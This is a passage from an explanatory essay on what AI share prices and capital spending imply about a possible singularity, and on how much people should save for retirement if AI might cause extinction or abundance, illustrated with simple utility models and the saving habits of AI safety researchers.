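Sarkar and Wells adjusted the test for changes in volatility instead. They found strong signs of a bubble in Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC during the current boom, and in Nvidia and Tesla earlier. They did not remove the effects of technology first, so rapidly improving profit prospects could have produced the same signs. The two studies' conclusions therefore conflict less than they appear to.

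Finding a bubble in AI shares would lower the probability of a singularity that we can infer from their prices, because part of the price would not reflect expected profits. But it would not show that a singularity is unlikely. The American railway network grew until 1916, and companies later abandoned about 63 percent of it, yet Wachter and Wachter report that output per head nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910.

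### If AI shares fall

In Andrew Chen's model, many different changes in expectations could cause a large fall in AI share prices. The table starts from a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity, with AI shares priced at 26.5 times their dividends. The rows on a smaller chance of a singularity and on extinction are Chen's own results, and the others apply his equations to further cases.

| What investors come to expect | AI share price, as a multiple of dividends | Fall |
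|---|---|---|
| One in five singularities causes extinction | 20.5 | 23% |
| The yearly chance of a singularity is only 0.5% | 15.5 | 42% |
| Government transfers will keep households' spending from falling | 11.8 | 55% |
| A singularity is impossible | 9.5 | 64% |
| Households will share fully in the gains | 9.1 | 66% |

AI share prices would fall further if households were promised compensation than if the chance of a singularity halved, even though the promise wouldn't change that chance. Some falls in AI shares would therefore be good news for workers. Shares can also fall because investors fear regulation, as in the sell-off of November 2026, and that need not make a singularity less likely.

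A fall in capital spending would be somewhat more informative, but the estimate from Wachter and Wachter's method would respond slowly. If the five companies cut their 2027 spending from $1,090 billion to the 2025 level of $381 billion, the implied productivity boom would fall only from 2.7-fold to 2.0-fold, because most of the money in the calculation would already have been spent. A cut that large would probably mean that managers had lost much more confidence than the change in the estimate suggests. It could also mean that lenders had stopped financing the companies or that the companies could not get enough electricity.

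The reason for the fall therefore matters more than its size. If AI shares fell because customers found that better models didn't help them and stopped buying more, a singularity would look less likely. If they fell because a rival began selling equally good AI at a tenth of the price, existing shareholders would lose money while the technology spread faster.

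## Saving for retirement when a singularity is possible

Anyone who pays into a pension gives up spending now to spend decades later, and a singularity before then could make that a very bad trade or an unusually good one. In January 2026 Elon Musk said on the podcast *Moonshots* that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" and that "it won't matter".

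### Musk's advice and the replies

*Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 and robots eventually to outnumber people. In his view, output would rise so much that everyone could have whatever they wanted, including better medical care than anyone can buy today, even without wages or savings.

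Elon Musk said that saving for retirement could become irrelevant in 10 to 12 years if the predictions he and others have made prove accurate, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk says AI might make retirement savings obsolete*. A saver needs advice that also allows for those predictions being wrong. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Musk has put the risk of human extinction from AI as high as 20 percent. That risk doesn't weaken his advice, because savings would be useless after extinction too, but abundance and extinction are not the only possibilities.

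The columnist Allison Schrager (2026), in *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, considers two other futures more likely. In one, AI resembles railways and electricity, which did not abruptly speed up growth. Share prices rise, but not enough to make up for how little Americans save, and retired people still have to pay human carers. In the other, AI speeds up innovation and might, for example, cure cancer, which would give people more years of retirement to pay for. She thinks carers' wages would probably rise too, because she doubts that robots can replace human company. If AI disappoints, share prices could fall for years and people would clearly need savings. She grants that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but doesn't think anyone should base a retirement plan on that possibility.

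Her second future is still much less extreme than Musk's, because people in it work for wages and pay for most of what they need. She also leaves out that people who stay healthy for ten extra years could work for some of them. In Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at the Wharton School, objects more directly that even if AI makes the world much richer, the wealth may not reach everyone.

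Musk repeated his advice on X in October. An accountant's reply, Money Talks News' *Elon Musk Says Saving for the Distant Future Is ‘Pointless.’*, points out that his readers don't have his fortune. It gives the average Social Security benefit for a retired worker as about $24,900 a year. Suppose a woman expects that benefit, earns $60,000 and can save $6,000 a year for 25 years at a real return of 4 percent. Each year's saving grows to about $16,000 over 25 years, which would raise her income in one year of retirement from $24,900 to about $40,800. With log utility, that gain is worth nearly five times what she gives up now. Even if a singularity would make her savings useless, following Musk's advice and saving nothing is better for her only if she puts the chance of a singularity before she retires above 79 percent.

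### Researchers who expect the worst

Some people have stopped saving for retirement because they expect to die before they reach it. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He still has the 401(k), a retirement account that American employers offer, that he opened while working at Google, but he hasn't added to it in a decade. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, quotes him as putting the chance that "we don't have a decade" at more than 50 percent.

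Business Insider asked Soares and five other AI safety researchers about their savings. The table combines two summaries of its report, Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and the Greek newspaper Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026).

| Researcher | Stated risk from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% for extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays in the maximum |
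| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% for catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Plans much as he otherwise would |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% for extinction within ten years | No contributions for about ten years |
| David Krueger | Over 50% for extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time on planning |
| Adam Gleave | 15% for catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more because of AI |
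| Andreas Kirsch | Catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Unchanged |

Six people are too few to represent the field, but the amounts they save don't follow the risks they state. Yampolskiy, who gives the highest figure, contributes as much as he can. He explains that a 99.9 percent chance of extinction leaves a 0.1 percent chance of survival, and in that case he would prefer not to be poor. That is a reason to save something, but it doesn't determine how much.

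### Denkenberger's rule

The engineer David Denkenberger has proposed multiplying the amount you would normally save by the probability that transformative AI will not arrive before you plan to retire. Someone who would otherwise save $10,000 a year and puts that probability at 50 percent would save $5,000. He reasons that transformative AI might kill everyone or make everyone extremely wealthy, and savings would not matter in either case. He offers the rule as a rough guide, and his own first calculations suggested saving somewhat more.

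A model with two periods shows how much more. A man earns $100 in the first period and nothing in the second, when he is retired. He is not impatient, and his savings earn no return after inflation. If he saves s dollars, he spends 100 − s now. With probability q, life stays normal and he spends s in retirement. Otherwise a singularity makes his savings useless. He chooses s to maximise

u(100 − s) + q · u(s),

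where u is the satisfaction he gets from spending. At the best choice, one more dollar of saving costs him exactly as much now as it is worth to him later, after allowing for the chance that he never needs it. An extra dollar is worth 1/c^γ to someone who spends c, with γ as in the Ramsey rule. So

1/(100 − s)^γ = q/s^γ, and therefore s/(100 − s) = q^(1/γ).

If q is 1, he saves $50. For any other q, the fraction of this normal amount that he should save is

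2q^(1/γ) / (1 + q^(1/γ)).

| Chance of normality | Denkenberger's rule | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 62% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6% |

The rule saves too little because it doesn't account for how poor he would be if life stayed normal. At even odds of a singularity, he would save $25 and spend $75 now, leaving himself a third as much for retirement. With log utility, an extra dollar would then be worth three times as much to him in retirement as it is now. Even after halving that for the chance of a singularity, the dollar is worth 1.5 times as much saved as spent, so he should save more. He should stop at about $33, where a dollar is worth the same to him either way.

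The rule is more accurate when retirement is short compared with working life. If forty years of work pay for twenty of retirement, the answers at even odds fall from 67 and 83 percent to 60 and 78 percent. With log utility and a very short retirement, the rule is almost exactly right. If γ is below 1, people who follow the rule can even save too much. At a γ of 0.53, the average of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's estimates from bond markets, the two-period answer is 43 percent. But few people would say they hardly mind being poor in old age, as a γ that low implies.

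Yampolskiy's 0.1 percent chance of survival would justify only 6 percent of normal saving with γ at 2, but that figure covers a whole century. If the risk is the same every year, it is 6.7 percent a year, and he has a 25 percent chance of reaching a retirement twenty years away. He should then save about two-thirds of the normal amount. His forecast also assumes that humanity does not change course, so if he thinks it might, his unconditional risk must be lower. For Soares, with exactly even odds of surviving each decade and a retirement thirty years away, the same method gives 22 percent of normal saving with log utility and 52 percent with γ at 2.

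Another reason to keep saving, often given on internet forums, is that every generation seems to expect some upheaval to make the old advice obsolete. Posters list the Second Coming, nuclear war, alien invasion and tiny machines that turn the planet into grey goo, none of which has happened. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. The industrial revolution also did transform society. Even so, a saver can learn from the record without concluding that AI won't transform society. Suppose he is 90 percent sure of a singularity before he retires, but sees a 30 percent chance that his reasoning is no better than that of earlier prophets, in which case he would put the probability at 5 percent. His overall credence should be about 65 percent, and with log utility he should save 52 percent of the normal amount, rather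 than the 18 percent he would save at 90 percent credence.

### When wages disappear and savings don't

Gleave reaches the opposite conclusion from Soares because he worries about his job. If machines do all the work and capital keeps its value, people will have to live on what they own.

Consider a woman with log utility who earns $100 in the first period and expects to earn $50 in the second, because she will work for part of it. If a singularity is impossible, she saves $25 and spends $75 in each period. Now suppose she gives a singularity a 50 percent chance. If it would end her wages but leave her savings intact, she maximises

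ln(100 − s) + 0.5 ln(50 + s) + 0.5 ln(s),

and the best choice is to save $42. The table compares this with other beliefs about what a singularity would do.

| What she expects | Amount saved |
|---|---|
| No singularity | $25 |
| 50%: savings become useless | $0 |
| 50%: wages vanish and savings keep their value | $42 |
| 40%: savings become useless; 10%: wages vanish and savings keep their value | $19 |

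Her credence in a singularity is the same in the last three rows, but her saving ranges from nothing to well above normal. One could also use the row where she saves nothing to defend Soares, since someone who already has other income or wealth for later life can reasonably stop saving at even odds of a singularity, and an old 401(k) might be enough.

In the last row, a small chance of losing her wages brings her saving from $0 back up to $19, because having neither wages nor savings would be a disaster for her. If she raised that chance to one in six and lowered the chance that her savings would be useless to one in three, she would save exactly $25, as if no singularity were possible.

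Some forum writers argue for saving more because AI shares could rise a thousandfold during a singularity. But for someone with log utility who would live only on her savings, the size of the return doesn't change how much she should save. Larger returns make each dollar saved buy more, but they also make her so much richer that an extra dollar matters less, and the two effects cancel. The return does affect which investments she should choose. Gleave has put about half his portfolio into companies that could gain from AI, such as CoreWeave and Micron, and the other half into broad share indexes. This is the insurance that Andrew Chen modelled, and Gleave adds that if AI turns out to matter less, he will have many years of wages to make up the loss. The insurance would fail if competition made AI so cheap that it replaced him without enriching its shareholders.

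How much to save therefore depends on what a person thinks money will buy after a singularity. Expecting extinction or widely shared abundance favours spending now, and if enough savers did so, interest rates would rise. Expecting a future in which only owners of capital have an income favours saving, as does expecting companies to sell life-extending treatments to the rich first. Fear of automation also gives a 30-year-old worker, who has decades of wages to lose, much more reason to save extra than it gives someone about to retire.

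### Plans that can be undone

Some people avoid pensions because they want access to their savings, not because they think the money will be useless. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was keeping his savings out of a 401(k) so that he could reach them in a war involving AI or some other disaster.

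In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, the programmer Jeff Kaufman (jefftk 2024) thinks people who avoid American retirement accounts because they expect a singularity soon are often making a mistake. His main example is a Roth 401(k), where workers pay in money that has already been taxed and owe no tax on its growth. The penalties for withdrawing money before age 59½ mostly apply to the growth. A worker can get her contributions back by moving them to a similar account outside her employer's plan, although she may have to leave the company first. She can also get the growth early by taking a fixed series of payments, or in certain kinds of hardship. The account has some protection in bankruptcy, and most means tests exclude it. Kaufman does not recommend it for money a worker expects to need soon.

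An employer's contribution can outweigh the US penalty for early withdrawal. If a company adds 50 cents to every dollar, a worker who withdraws the money early and pays a 10 percent penalty still has $1.35 before income tax for each dollar she put in, as long as she stayed long enough to keep the company's share. One AI safety researcher in London said in 2022 that nobody at his workplace paid in more than the minimum. That is easier to defend in Britain than in the United States, because British workers normally can't withdraw pension money before 55.

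The two-period model gives a rough estimate of how much access to savings matters. Suppose a saver thinks a singularity has a 50 percent chance of happening, and that if it does, she has a 60 percent chance of seeing it coming early enough to spend her savings first. A dollar in a locked account has a 50 percent chance of being useful to her. In an accessible account, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80 percent. If spending the money early would be worth as much to her as spending it in retirement, then with log utility she should save 89 percent of the normal amount if the account is accessible, compared with 67 percent if it is locked.

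Not saving is harder to undo than saving. Denkenberger expects most of his readers to be young enough to reconsider as they learn more, but those who start later have to save more each year. Someone who saves $6,000 a year from age 30 to 65, at a real return of 4 percent, ends up with about $442,000. To reach that sum, she would need to save $7,900 a year if she started at 35, and $14,800 if she started at 45. She would also need wages to catch up, and she wouldn't have them in the future where savings matter most.

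For many households, an emergency is a more pressing reason to save than retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of American adults had set aside enough for three months of expenses. The others could need emergency savings next year, regardless of how AI develops by 2050.

### What saving reveals about a credence

People who warn of extinction and still pay into a pension may believe what they say, because even in the simplest model the same amount of saving is compatible with different credences. Suppose a man saves 80 percent of the normal amount, and a singularity would make his savings useless. His credence in a singularity before retirement is then 33 percent if γ is 1, 56 percent if γ is 2 and 80 percent if γ is 4. An observer can't tell whether he thinks a singularity unlikely or probable without knowing how much he would mind being poor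 in old age. If he also fears losing his wages, he could save the normal amount and still think a singularity as likely as not.

People also save for reasons that have little to do with forecasts. Mowshowitz told Business Insider that his planning gives him and his family security, and some forum writers keep saving because it helps them feel that life is normal. For a person with a comfortable income, those feelings may be worth more than anything else the money would buy. Yampolskiy is well off and avoids luxuries, so he gives up little by contributing the maximum. Others never change the contribution their employer first set.

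*You can't really bet on doom*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a person certain of doom might as well empty her pension, remortgage her house and enjoy the next five years. Soares has apparently not emptied his 401(k). That fits his stated view, since he does not think extinction is inevitable and works to prevent it. A credence somewhat above 50 percent still leaves a good chance that he will want the money.

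Larger sacrifices are better evidence of belief, although they don't give a precise probability either. Krueger says he has given up enormous financial rewards to work on AI risk and has chosen not to have children. Someone who expected an ordinary future would have little reason to give up the money, whereas almost anyone might neglect a pension. A high credence would be hardest to reconcile with the behaviour of a worker who struggles to pay her bills, says she is 99 percent sure that money will be useless within ten years, and still puts a normal share of her wages into an account she can't open until she is 60.
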